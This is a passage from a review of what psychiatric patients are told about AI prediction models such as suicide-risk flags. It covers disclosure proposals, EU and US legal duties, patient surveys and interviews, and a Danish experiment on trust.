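Many ethicists think that what patients must be told depends on how the AI is used. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that background software needs no separate signed form, but that patients should generally be told about AI that meaningfully influences a diagnosis, prognosis, treatment choice or counselling. A common second test is how far a human can check the output before anyone acts on it. If the clinician can easily catch an error, a brief notice may be enough.

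Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a short disclosure procedure for busy clinics. The patient first hears, in one sentence, that an AI system will assist and a human remains responsible. A 30-second "fact label" then gives the intended use, the main limitations and any groups for whom the system works less well, with a link for patients who want more. The clinician then asks the patient to say in their own words what the AI adds and where its limits are, and offers review by a human alone, without penalty. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes 60 to 90 seconds, but they have not tried it on patients. Their sample wording also tells the patient that a system is 97% accurate overall, a figure that would mean little if the system were predicting a rare event.

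Psychiatric predictions differ in how easily they can be checked. A clinician can check a positive depression screen with a diagnostic interview within the hour. A ranked list of antidepressants cannot be checked that quickly, because neither the patient nor the clinician will know for weeks whether the top drug suits her. A suicide flag is the hardest to check, because the clinician has to ask the patient, and if she says she is fine, the clinician cannot tell a false alarm from a concealed intention. A rule that requires more disclosure when the stakes are higher and the prediction is harder to check should therefore require the most for suicide models, which clinics have the most reason to keep quiet about.

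The scheme also does not specify who rates the model. A clinic that wants to spare its staff an awkward conversation has a reason to class its model as low-risk background software, and patients who have not been told about the model cannot object.

### Notice without a choice

Some people think that telling Anna about the model achieves little if she can do nothing about it. The patients interviewed for *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* saw transparency as a way to keep control over their own health, and worried that they would lose that control without it. A line in a privacy leaflet saying that the clinic "may use automated tools" gives a patient no control.

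The best argument for telling patients about a model they cannot refuse is that they can still use the information. A patient who knows about the model can point out that a diagnosis in her record is wrong, ask why the clinician is pressing her about suicide, complain, or go elsewhere. Letting patients opt out also creates a problem, because the clinic then has to exclude their records from a program that runs on all records automatically. Offering an opt-out that doesn't work is worse than telling patients that the model runs on everyone.

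Still, the argument about empty notice shows what a bare notice lacks. Anna can act on a notice only if it tells her what data the model used, whom to ask, and what happens if she disagrees.

### Capacity, coercion and refusing to be scored

A psychiatric patient's capacity to consent can come and go. In *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health*, Putica, Khanna and colleagues (2025) drew on 83 studies to build an ethical framework for computational psychiatry. They want services to document how a patient's capacity fluctuates, specify when staff should revisit consent, and define in advance who decides for a patient who lacks capacity and when staff may override a refusal.

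Timing matters in relapse monitoring. A person with psychosis would usually agree to phone monitoring while well. If the model works, it will flag her when she is becoming unwell and may no longer want anyone to see the flag. Staff therefore have to tell her at the start what they will do if she disputes a flag.

Disputing an output is also harder in psychiatry than elsewhere in medicine, because staff may take a patient's disagreement with a program about her state of mind as a sign that she lacks insight or is hiding something. Putica and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on such tools can disguise paternalism if outputs override what patients say about their own experience, and that acting early on a suicide-risk algorithm may override the autonomy of people who reject its prediction. Their framework requires services to identify and negotiate these conflicts but does not rank the competing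 values, so a clinic that adopts it still has to decide whose view prevails.

A detained patient may agree to be scored to seem cooperative, and an outpatient who fears detention may hesitate to ask what the score was. The possibility of coercion also makes it more harmful not to tell patients about the model. If Anna was admitted to hospital after her assessment and later learned that a program had prompted the questions, she might trust the clinic less than if staff had told her at the outset.

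*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a paper about clinicians who use large language models, bears on whether patients may refuse to be scored by a psychiatric prediction model. It argues that autonomy alone does not give patients an unrestricted right to decide which thinking aids a clinician may use. Patients do have strong claims over what happens to their bodies, who sees their health information and which decisions staff make about their care. The strength of a refusal depends on the interest behind it, such as a worry about an outside vendor holding the data, weak human oversight, past discrimination, or a model that nobody has validated in the patient's population.

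Under this approach, some patients would have stronger grounds than others for refusing the use of a suicide model. An American Indian patient would have strong grounds if the local model's flag carried almost no information for that group, as in one health service in Spittal and colleagues' review. A patient who fears involuntary admission also has a serious interest, although it concerns what staff do with the output more than the calculation. A patient who just dislikes computers would have a weaker case.

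*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* offers a simpler test, under which clinicians should respect a patient's refusal if a clinically reasonable alternative exists and refusing causes neither unjustified delay nor worse care. Anna's clinic has an alternative, the questionnaire it already uses. The clinic's best counterargument is that people who intend to conceal a plan have the most reason to opt out, so a general right to refuse would remove some of the patients the model is for. Staff might also start to treat refusal itself as a warning sign, in which case patients could no longer refuse freely.

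In practice, patients can already refuse a model that needs them to supply data, for example by declining to record their voice or leaving their phone at home. Refusing is harder when the model runs on existing records, because the clinic needs nothing further from the patient.

### European data-protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that makes significant decisions about people solely by automated means must tell them so. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. It must do both when it obtains their data, and again if they ask.

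In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, clarified what counts as meaningful information. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The assessor told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". However, the information it sent her implied that her credit was very good.

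The judges held that people in CK's position have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, and an organisation cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated. The judges said it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

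For a simple suicide model, a clinic could explain a flag in one sentence, such as "Without last year's emergency visit, the program would not have flagged you." This describes how the model calculates its result, but a patient could easily hear it as a statement about what causes suicide attempts, so it needs a caution.

The court's decision on trade secrets is relevant to hospitals that buy a commercial model. A company that wants to protect its method must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a general rule, if access would compromise a trade secret. The ruling lets CK check that the data about her are correct, but it does not discuss error rates or entitle her to know how often such scores are wrong.

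These rules apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a psychiatrist normally decides on treatment after the model flags a patient. But the CJEU read that condition broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

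Lawyers could argue either way about whether a suicide flag is an automated decision. In Stumbo and colleagues' trial, a flag alone can trigger the full assessment, which supports calling it one. However, an extra conversation is probably less significant than losing a contract, and a person decides everything that follows. Neither case was about health care, so the question is unsettled.

Somewhat perversely, a clinic that keeps a clinician in charge, as nearly every ethicist recommends, probably has no duty to explain the model. Its patients still have the right to a copy of their personal data, and the judges treated CK's credit profile as data she could obtain this way. By the same reasoning, a European patient should be able to request the model's output about her, subject to any restrictions in national law, but not an explanation of how the model reached it.

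### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its duties take effect in stages. One transparency duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. A program that scores records in the background does not interact with patients, so this duty does not apply to it.

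Two other provisions look more promising. Under paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations must tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a significant decision if they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover a psychiatrist who acted on a model's flag.

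The duty to inform and the right to an explanation, in Articles 26(11) and 86 of the EU AI Act, do not cover most psychiatric models because they apply only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* describes two routes to high-risk status. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, while medical device software becomes high-risk through Annex I and Article 6(1) if an outside body must assess it before sale. A suicide model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore triggers neither the duty nor the right.

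Some psychiatric tools may also fall under Annex III. It includes emergency patient triage, which could cover a model that ranks people arriving in an emergency department after self-harm. It also includes emotion recognition, which could cover a depression screener that analyzes a person's voice. Whether depression counts as an emotion for this purpose is debatable, and developers have a reason to argue that it does not.

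The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, also postpones the main high-risk rules, including Article 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. A system already in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

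Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and that date appears to stand. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a hospital could argue that no system qualifies.

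The gap for medical devices may widen. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a December 2025 European Commission proposal would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

If Anna lived in Munich and her clinic used a certified suicide prediction model whose flags a psychiatrist reviews, EU law would probably entitle her to a copy of the model's output about her on request, and little more. In Rome, she would also have to be told that the clinic used the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Article 7 of Italy's Law No. 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care, with no exception for medical devices.

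### American rules

No general federal statute requires American clinicians to tell patients about a prediction model, so the duties come from the states. Texas comes closest to covering psychiatric models. Its Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment drawn from the medical record. A ranked list of antidepressants fits this description well. A suicide flag only prompts a closer look, so a clinic could argue that it is neither a diagnosis nor a course of treatment. The law requires practitioners to disclose that they use AI, but not to explain how it works or give its error rates.

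Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to add a disclaimer and say how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has reviewed are exempt. The law does not apply to a model that only sends a number to a clinician's screen, because that model writes nothing to the patient.

Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy in August 2025. Therapists there may not let AI detect emotions or mental states. Before they use AI to support a session that they record or transcribe, they must tell the patient that they will use it and for what purpose, and get written consent. The law does not cover physicians, so a psychiatrist may use a voice-based depression screener that a psychologist may not. Other states have followed. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) lists rules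 in California and Rhode Island on AI use, patient consent and bias.

Federal rules have focused on clinicians. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies medical-record software, issued a rule with new requirements for decision-support tools. According to Healthcare Dive, the rule lets a limited set of users look up a predictive tool's value, intended use and known risks, and how the developer maintains it. They can also look up results on validity and fairness, so this is the only American rule that can give clinicians access to error rates.

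Patients have no right to see any of this information. The rule also doesn't cover every model. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the duty as applying to tools that developers supply as part of certified software, which probably excludes a suicide model that a health system built for itself.

The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, published a proposal on 29 December 2025, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that would "fully remove" these "model card" requirements. It was still a proposal in late August 2026. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

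The first of those reasons is a serious one, since a page that clinicians never open helps nobody, but usefulness to the clinician is too narrow a test. If Anna asks how often the model is wrong, her clinician needs to find the answer, and developers have published few suicide models in a form that others can test.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of these models as medical devices. Federal law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. This gives developers a reason to explain a model to clinicians, but not to patients. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. These nonbinding principles include patients among the people who may need information about a device's performance and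 limitations. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, such as therapy chatbots, which raise different questions from a model that scores patient records.

### What professional bodies ask for

Professional guidance goes further than most laws. The American Medical Association's principles on AI, first adopted in 2023, call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions. In 2025 the American Psychological Association advised psychologists to explain the purpose, benefits and risks of AI tools as part of informed consent. Neither asks clinicians to give patients a tool's sensitivity or positive predictive value.

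Individual authors have proposed stricter rules for mental health care. Pillay (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, combined the codes of four American professional associations with AI principles from governments and companies. The resulting guidelines call for clinicians to disclose every use of AI in treatment, explain its limitations and possible effect on diagnosis, and let clients opt out, with a human alternative where feasible. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends that clinicians disclose only material uses of decision support and obtain consent when law or context requires it. This narrower rule is easier to follow, but it leaves clinicians with the disputed question of whether a suicide flag is material.

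The table lists what patients are entitled to under the binding rules. None of these rules requires a clinic to tell patients the model's error rates.

| Rule | Applies to | What the patient must receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Significant decisions that are solely automated | Notice and an explanation | In force |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Systems that interact with people | Notice | In force since August 2026 |
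| AI Act, Article 26(11) | High-risk uses in Annex III | Notice | Starts December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on Annex III systems | An explanation, on request | Not postponed, but its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | AI in a patient's care | Notice | In force |
| Texas, SB 1188 | AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Notice | In force |
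| California, AB 3030 | Unreviewed clinical messages by generative AI | Notice | In force |
| Illinois, 2025 therapy law | AI support in recorded or transcribed sessions | Written notice of the use and its purpose, and a request for consent | In force |
| US rule on record software | Predictive tools supplied with certified software | Nothing; the information goes to clinicians | In force; repeal proposed |

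### Consent forms in AI trials

The duty to inform is strictest in research, because participants normally sign a form that an ethics committee has approved, so disclosure should be best there. Su, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) by collecting the publicly posted consent forms of 114 trials that involved AI, 11 of them in psychiatry.

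In 66 of the 114 forms (58%), the researchers did not state the type of AI or what they would use it for. Some trial teams evidently had this information, because only 34 left the AI method out of their public registry entries. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks. Only 16 were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written below college level. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. Thirteen forms included a visual aid, but only one of those explained what the AI does.

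These figures are an indirect guide to what participants learned, because posted forms can differ from the ones people signed and staff may have explained more aloud. The test was also lenient in some respects. A form that says "we will use deep learning to analyse your scans" names a type of AI and its use but does not tell the participant how often the analysis is wrong.

Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements for future consent forms. Forms would have to explain the AI's role and degree of autonomy, present its risks as prominently as its benefits, include at least one visual aid tested for comprehension, and let people choose what happens to their data if they withdraw. Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, rated the items out of 5, giving the highest average score (4.9) to those on data governance and the lowest (3.7) to those on readability and accessibility.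 Researchers would have to acknowledge uncertainty and disclose algorithmic risks, such as weaker performance in some groups, but would not have to report the model's sensitivity, positive predictive value or any other error rate.

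## Surveys and interviews: what patients say they want to know

Most of the binding rules entitle patients to little more than notice. In surveys and interviews, patients usually say they want more than that, but they disagree about how much more.

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,488 American adults about AI in health care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Only 7% thought telling them had little or no importance.

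Pew also asked whether providers should tell patients when AI performs each of six tasks. The share saying yes was 81% for making a diagnosis and for analysing scans, 72% for taking notes during an appointment, and 56% for scheduling one. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say yes for the tasks closest to medical decisions. Pew did not ask about anything like a model that predicts suicide risk. Such a model can have consequences like those of a diagnosis, but it runs out of patients' sight, as scheduling does. The survey cannot show which similarity would matter more to patients.

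When asked whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, 46% of adults were unsure, 37% said no and 16% said yes. Some of those who said no may be wrong, as Anna would be. Of those who said yes, 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. Among all adults, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, three times the share who were comfortable with the say they had.

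### Reasons and accuracy

Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, asked what people would want to hear beyond the fact that AI is being used, which Pew did not ask. They surveyed 500 American adults through an online panel in September 2022, and 43% said they had been told at some point that they had a mental illness.

Of the 500 respondents, 73% thought it very important to know if AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 51% if it had played a small one. When the question described a program that recommended starting an antidepressant, 71% thought it very important for the doctor to mention the program. (A table in the paper gives 77.6%, but that row repeats the racial breakdown of the sample, so 71% is probably right.) Of several features of an AI program for depression, respondents gave the highest rating to understanding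 the individual factors behind their own risk, which 80% called very important.

If a program made the right mental health diagnosis 90% of the time but could not explain why, 77% of respondents would be uncomfortable receiving a diagnosis from it. If it were right 98% of the time, 58% would still be uncomfortable.

The survey could not establish that people care more about reasons than accuracy, though its answers suggest they may. It did not include an equally accurate program that could explain itself, so nobody knows how much of the discomfort an explanation would remove. Many respondents disliked the idea of a program delivering the diagnosis at all, and only 25% were comfortable with AI telling someone they had depression, whatever its accuracy. The share who felt comfortable with the unexplained program rose from 22% to 40% in the question that gave it greater accuracy. For a rare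 event such as a suicide attempt, patients would learn little about a program even from an accuracy figure of 98%.

In a later study, *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. They showed them a mock-up of a screen with an invented woman's risk of postpartum depression. Most patients wanted to know how accurate the program was, and ideally how accurate it was for them personally, which no accuracy study can determine.

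The patients generally wanted to see everything that went into the estimate, including things they could not change, but in ordinary words instead of terms used in the records behind the model, such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy). Patients also had trouble with the cut-off for a mental health referral, which the tool recommended above 30%. One patient had assumed that treatment would start at 75% or 80%.

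Another patient assumed a result was accurate because the hospital had posted it: "it's in my patient portal, I'm thinking that it's accurate for me." A clinic that releases a number without comment risks giving patients the same impression.

People with psychosis have gone into more detail about errors. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, drew on the same 58 British interviews as their earlier paper on phone monitoring. The interviewees wanted staff to admit from the start that relapse alerts would sometimes be wrong, and to explain what would happen then. Some would forgive early mistakes, but repeated false alarms were less acceptable, and one person compared them to "the boy who cried wolf".

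The patients saw harm in both kinds of error. A false alarm could bring blame or unnecessary treatment, or make someone so afraid of relapse that they became unwell. A missed relapse could falsely reassure a person until they no longer wanted help. Several thought missed relapses were worse, because a patient can discuss a false alarm with a clinician. If the system made a mistake, they wanted to be told quickly, with an apology. One would take part only if a mistaken alert did not stay on the record.

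Eisner and colleagues sum this up as a demand for openness about sensitivity and specificity, but the people they quote are less technical. They ask for a plain admission that the system makes mistakes and a plan for when it does. A clinic could provide both without reporting either measure, but patients, who are best placed to judge a false alarm, would then still not know how common false alarms are.

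### What the clinic will do with the result

Patients asked about suicide risk models mostly accept having their risk calculated, and worry more about the consequences. *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*, by Yarborough and Stumbo, drew on a survey of 1,357 members of a large American health system, developed with the help of focus groups of 23 patients and relatives. Respondents supported the use of their records in principle, but were concerned about privacy and preferred that only clinicians they trusted see the result. They also feared stigma, anxiety and damage to their relationship with the clinician.

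The framework that Yarborough and Stumbo built from this work includes a right to informed consent and a choice about whether to conceal or reveal one's risk. Letting patients conceal their risk would defeat part of the purpose of a suicide model. Clinicians, administrators and model developers also contributed to the framework, so it doesn't reflect only patients' wishes.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), for which Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 62 patients in three health systems in 2020. When the patients first heard about the idea of a suicide risk model, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. An earlier questionnaire given to 102 psychiatric inpatients also drew few negative reactions.

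Thirteen of the 62 participants feared that approaching people about their risk could cause anxiety or even suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared coercion, and only one of them was also in the first group. Some had been through an involuntary admission or a police visit to their home. One said their first thought would be "what are you going to do to me?" Another participant worried that insurers would use the result to refuse cover, and several noticed that medical records leave out things they considered important, such as family history and access to guns.

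Yarborough and colleagues respond to the fear of causing suicidal thoughts by citing a review which found that asking people about suicide does not make them more suicidal and may help. This is reassuring about discussing suicide with patients, but it does not show how a patient is affected by learning that a program has ranked her in the top 5% for risk, which is a different experience from answering a question.

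Forty of the 62 interviewees came from the pilots at Kaiser Permanente Washington and HealthPartners, where the model had flagged them but clinicians had not told them. The interviewers therefore asked about the conversation that followed the flag, and then about suicide models in general. Most had no complaint. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, 16 of 20 said they usually filled in a depression questionnaire at each visit and expected questions about suicide. The interviews are good evidence that flagged patients tolerate a check-in, but they do not show whether patients would still tolerate it if they knew about the flag.

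The 62 participants largely agreed on who should raise the subject. They strongly preferred a mental health professional trained in suicide assessment, ideally a therapist they already knew. Fifty found it acceptable for the health system to contact people at risk without waiting for an appointment, and many saw such a call as a sign that somebody cared. Some would rather get an email, which would give them time to think before answering.

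People with psychosis also feared coercion, and more strongly, because many had experienced it. Some expected an alert to lead to forced admission or a higher dose of medication. One, who had been detained and medicated against their will, worried that the system would "incriminate" them just as relations with staff had improved. Others feared that overworked staff would do nothing and leave them alone with a warning. Interviewees' fear of alerts depended heavily on whether they trusted their clinical team.

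Patients also need to hear the plan for responding to an alert before monitoring begins. Eisner and colleagues suggest that patients could write down in advance what they want to happen after an alert. Interviewees also wanted to decide who receives the alert. Some would welcome a relative's involvement, while one man thought messages about his low mood would frighten his wife. Nearly all agreed that monitoring must be voluntary and that access to care should not depend on it, though a few suspected that staff would label anyone who declined as uncooperative.

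### Whether people want the score itself

A patient may want to know how a model works but not what it predicted for her. Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt (2026), in *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’*, interviewed 25 people in the UK aged 16 to 25 about tools that estimate the risk of developing depression or anxiety. The title quotes a participant, and most participants were sceptical about at least one aspect of the tools. They wanted to know how the tool calculates a score, what the score means, and who would hold the data. One imagined an employer rejecting an applicant because of a high score.

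Participants saw possible benefits and harms in both high and low scores. A high score might confirm what someone already felt and get them help sooner, but it might also make them watch constantly for symptoms. A low score might be a relief, or persuade someone who was struggling that nothing was wrong. One participant said that "low risk doesn't mean no risk", which agrees with the accuracy studies.

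The young people also noticed a trade-off for developers. They thought phone data would probably reveal more about their mental health than medical records would, but they were less willing to share it.

*Feasibility and Acceptability of a Prevention-Focused Screener for Perinatal Depression Risk* (Krishnamurti, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses six questions to predict depression later in pregnancy among women who have no symptoms in the first trimester. Of the 255 women in Pittsburgh who completed it, 80% thought it would be helpful to know their risk, and 35% (90 women) were concerned that knowing would make them more anxious about becoming depressed. A further 15% were concerned that they would be unable to prevent it. On average the women chose fewer than one concern each, so these figures may reflect their main worry more than all their worries.

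The tool classed 51 of the 255 as at risk. These 51 patients were somewhat less comfortable than the others about sharing their answers with their obstetric team. Seven of them feared a report to child protective services, compared with 10 of the other 204, a difference that could be due to chance. The patients who saw the mock-up of a postpartum depression score raised the same fear. A clinic that uses such a tool needs to be able to tell a mother whether the result can reach the authorities.

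The women in Pittsburgh never saw their results, so the 35% reflects how they expected to feel. When asked how they would like to receive a result, 59% chose the patient portal and 30% chose an in-person conversation. The young people in the UK instead wanted a professional to confirm the score and talk through the options, and they disliked the idea of an email recommending therapy.

People with psychosis were divided about receiving relapse alerts themselves. Some would welcome them, especially if they lived alone. Others expected to panic, and one thought they might switch off their phone. One suggested that a message mentioning "signs of relapse" and offering something to do about them would be less alarming than one saying the person was relapsing.

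Because opinion is so split, it makes sense to ask each patient beforehand whether she wants her result when she takes part from the start, as with a depression screener or a monitoring app. This works less well for a suicide model that runs on records, because asking Anna whether she wants to hear about her risk already suggests that she is at risk.

### Percentages, pictures and labels

Patients also have views on what form the information should take. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 people in England who had experienced depression and, separately, 22 general practitioners (GPs) about a model that would predict whether someone's depression was likely to return.

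Some patients doubted that percentages belonged in the conversation. One thought that people would "glaze over" if told they had a 63% chance of something. Another thought depression was too personal for statistics, but a third patient found it comforting that someone might measure it like blood pressure. Most people in both groups preferred "1 in 10" to "10%". One woman liked hearing about a group of 40 people because she could picture the other 39 standing with her. Everyone liked pictures, such as 100 faces with some coloured differently.

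Some patients and GPs preferred the words low, medium and high to numbers. Most GPs thought these words were too vague if a patient asked what "high" meant, and one patient pointed out that a red category might not suit an anxious person. The interviews therefore support offering a simple description first and the number to anyone who wants it. The case for "1 in 10" rests partly on GPs' guesses about what laypeople would understand, and people sometimes misread formats they like. One patient in the mock-up study imagined getting a score of 100 and thinking they had passed.

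Both groups agreed that a high result is useless without a plan. The patients wanted at least a discussion of early warning signs and what to do about them, though they did not insist on a new treatment. One GP worried that patients would come across a score in their online records before anyone had explained it.

A label like the one on a food packet could put much of this information in one place. The studies of patients' reactions come from heart care, so they show only roughly what psychiatric patients might want. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held written online discussions with 42 American patients about four imagined uses of AI, including a smartwatch and a stethoscope that detects heart murmurs. Thirty-three of the 42 thought AI software needs labels.

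Participants wanted to know the tool's purpose, who made it, how accurate it was, what its limitations were, whether it had been tested on people like them, who checks it, whether anyone might sell their data, how it would affect their doctor's decision, and what it would cost them. Some doubted that a label could explain all this without confusing people or oversimplifying, and suggested a consent form, a video or a talk with the doctor instead. Participants were less interested in hearing about minor uses, such as scheduling.

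Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, drafted labels to be read on a phone and discussed them with 18 heart patients. One label described a smartwatch app that looks for an irregular heartbeat, and the other described a program that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Each had eight screens, starting with a summary and then covering topics such as warnings, accuracy, limitations and regulatory status. The patients still wanted more detail. Li and colleagues' proposed 30-second label would have to leave out most of what these patients asked for.

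The heart patients also relied on signs that someone else had checked the tool, such as approval by a regulator. A health system that runs a suicide model it built itself may have no such approval. Finding out whether a label changes anyone's trust takes an experiment that varies the label's contents, because reactions to a draft cannot show this.

### Six facts and who asked for them

The table lists six facts and, for each, the studies in which people asked for it or said it mattered. If a study is missing from a row, its researchers may not have raised the subject.

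| Fact | Studies of mental health tools | Other health care |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: that AI is in use, and what for | Benda and colleagues (survey) | Yam and colleagues; Stroud and colleagues |
| Data used | Higson-Sweeney and colleagues | Stroud and colleagues |
| Accuracy | Eisner and colleagues; Benda and colleagues (interviews) | Stroud and colleagues |
| Reasons for the result | Benda and colleagues (survey); Benda and colleagues (interviews); Higson-Sweeney and colleagues | Stroud and colleagues |
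| Who sees the result | Yarborough and Stumbo; Eisner and colleagues; Higson-Sweeney and colleagues | Stroud and colleagues |
| What follows | Yarborough and colleagues; Eisner and colleagues; Moriarty and colleagues | Stroud and colleagues |

As the accuracy row shows, people say they want to know how accurate a tool is. But none of these studies asked them to choose between particular error rates, so the studies do not show whether patients want to be told the positive predictive value.

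### How far to trust stated wishes

Researchers did not show people their own results in any of the mental health studies. The patients in the suicide pilots did not know about their flags, the pregnant women did not receive their scores, and the other participants discussed invented patients or tools that did not yet exist. People often misjudge how they will feel about news before they receive it.

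Participants' answers also depended on how the researchers described the tools. Eisner and colleagues explained machine learning step by step, using YouTube and Netflix as examples, but a minority of interviewees still did not seem to understand it. Higson-Sweeney and colleagues described their tools as giving a score or a label, and found that participants then tended to think in terms of high and low risk, although a model can give a probability instead.

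The samples lean towards people who are well enough and interested enough to take part. Higson-Sweeney and colleagues recruited mainly through social media and excluded anyone in acute distress. Moriarty and colleagues excluded people with a history of severe mental illness. Of the 42 people who discussed AI in heart care, 34 had at least a bachelor's degree. The suicide interviews reached more relevant patients, because the model had flagged the participants at two of the three sites, but only 62 of the 146 patients invited took part.

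A survey percentage can be misleading when many people don't respond. Krishnamurti and colleagues reached 787 women through the patient portal, and 255 finished the survey. Of those, 204 (80%) thought it would help to know their risk, which is about a quarter of the women reached. The views of the women who didn't finish are unknown. Pew's sample is much better, but its survey asked only about notice and choice.

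Respondents also give up nothing by saying yes to more information. Pew did not ask whether they would spend two minutes of a short appointment hearing about a model. As Benda and colleagues point out, patients seldom hear how a blood test or a brain scan works or how often it is wrong, and AI seems to face a higher standard. Asking the same survey questions about blood tests would show whether people want error rates for AI in particular or say yes to any information.

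Patients may also not read the information they say they want. The Pittsburgh researchers invited women through the patient portal, where most respondents said they would like to get their results, and offered a $20 gift card for about ten minutes' work. Of the 787 women who saw the invitation, 498 never opened the link. They may have been avoiding a research survey more than information about their own health, but a clinic that posts its model's error rates in the portal should expect many patients not to open them.

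## Randomised experiments: does telling patients about a model change their trust?

Surveys and interviews show what people want to hear about a model. To learn how the information affects them, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. Several teams have run such experiments, nearly always with trust as the outcome, and one team studied psychiatric patients.

### Four slides for Danish patients

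For *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*, Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues invited 6,000 randomly selected adult patients of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region to an online survey in May 2023. About one in six (992 people) completed it. Their median age was 35, 70% were women, and just over half had a mood disorder as their most severe diagnosis.

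The survey software assigned each person to one of three groups based on the fraction of a second at which they opened the link, which is effectively random. One group read four slides about a psychiatric decision made with the help of a model, the second read four slides about an ordinary decision, and the third read nothing. The second group was included to separate the effect of learning about models from the effect of reading something friendly about psychiatric care.

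Patients read on the model slides that a computer can use old records, say 10,000 of them, to learn how staff reach a diagnosis, and can then suggest one for a new patient, which staff weigh alongside their own observations. They then read an invented conversation in which a doctor treating a patient for anxiety explains that a program has analysed the record and suggested depression. The doctor says that on reflection the suggestion seems right, and asks permission to go through the symptoms. The patient has had the same thought. The last slide listed other uses, such as choosing a treatment or detecting a worsening of depression or psychosis, and ended with reassurances that staff can use models only if these "have been shown to perform reliably" and that health professionals always make the final decision.

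The slides gave no error rates and did not mention false alarms or missed cases. The Danish patients got only two of the four things a clinic might tell Anna, notice and a short account of how a model works. The example was also the easiest possible, because doctor, patient and program all agreed.

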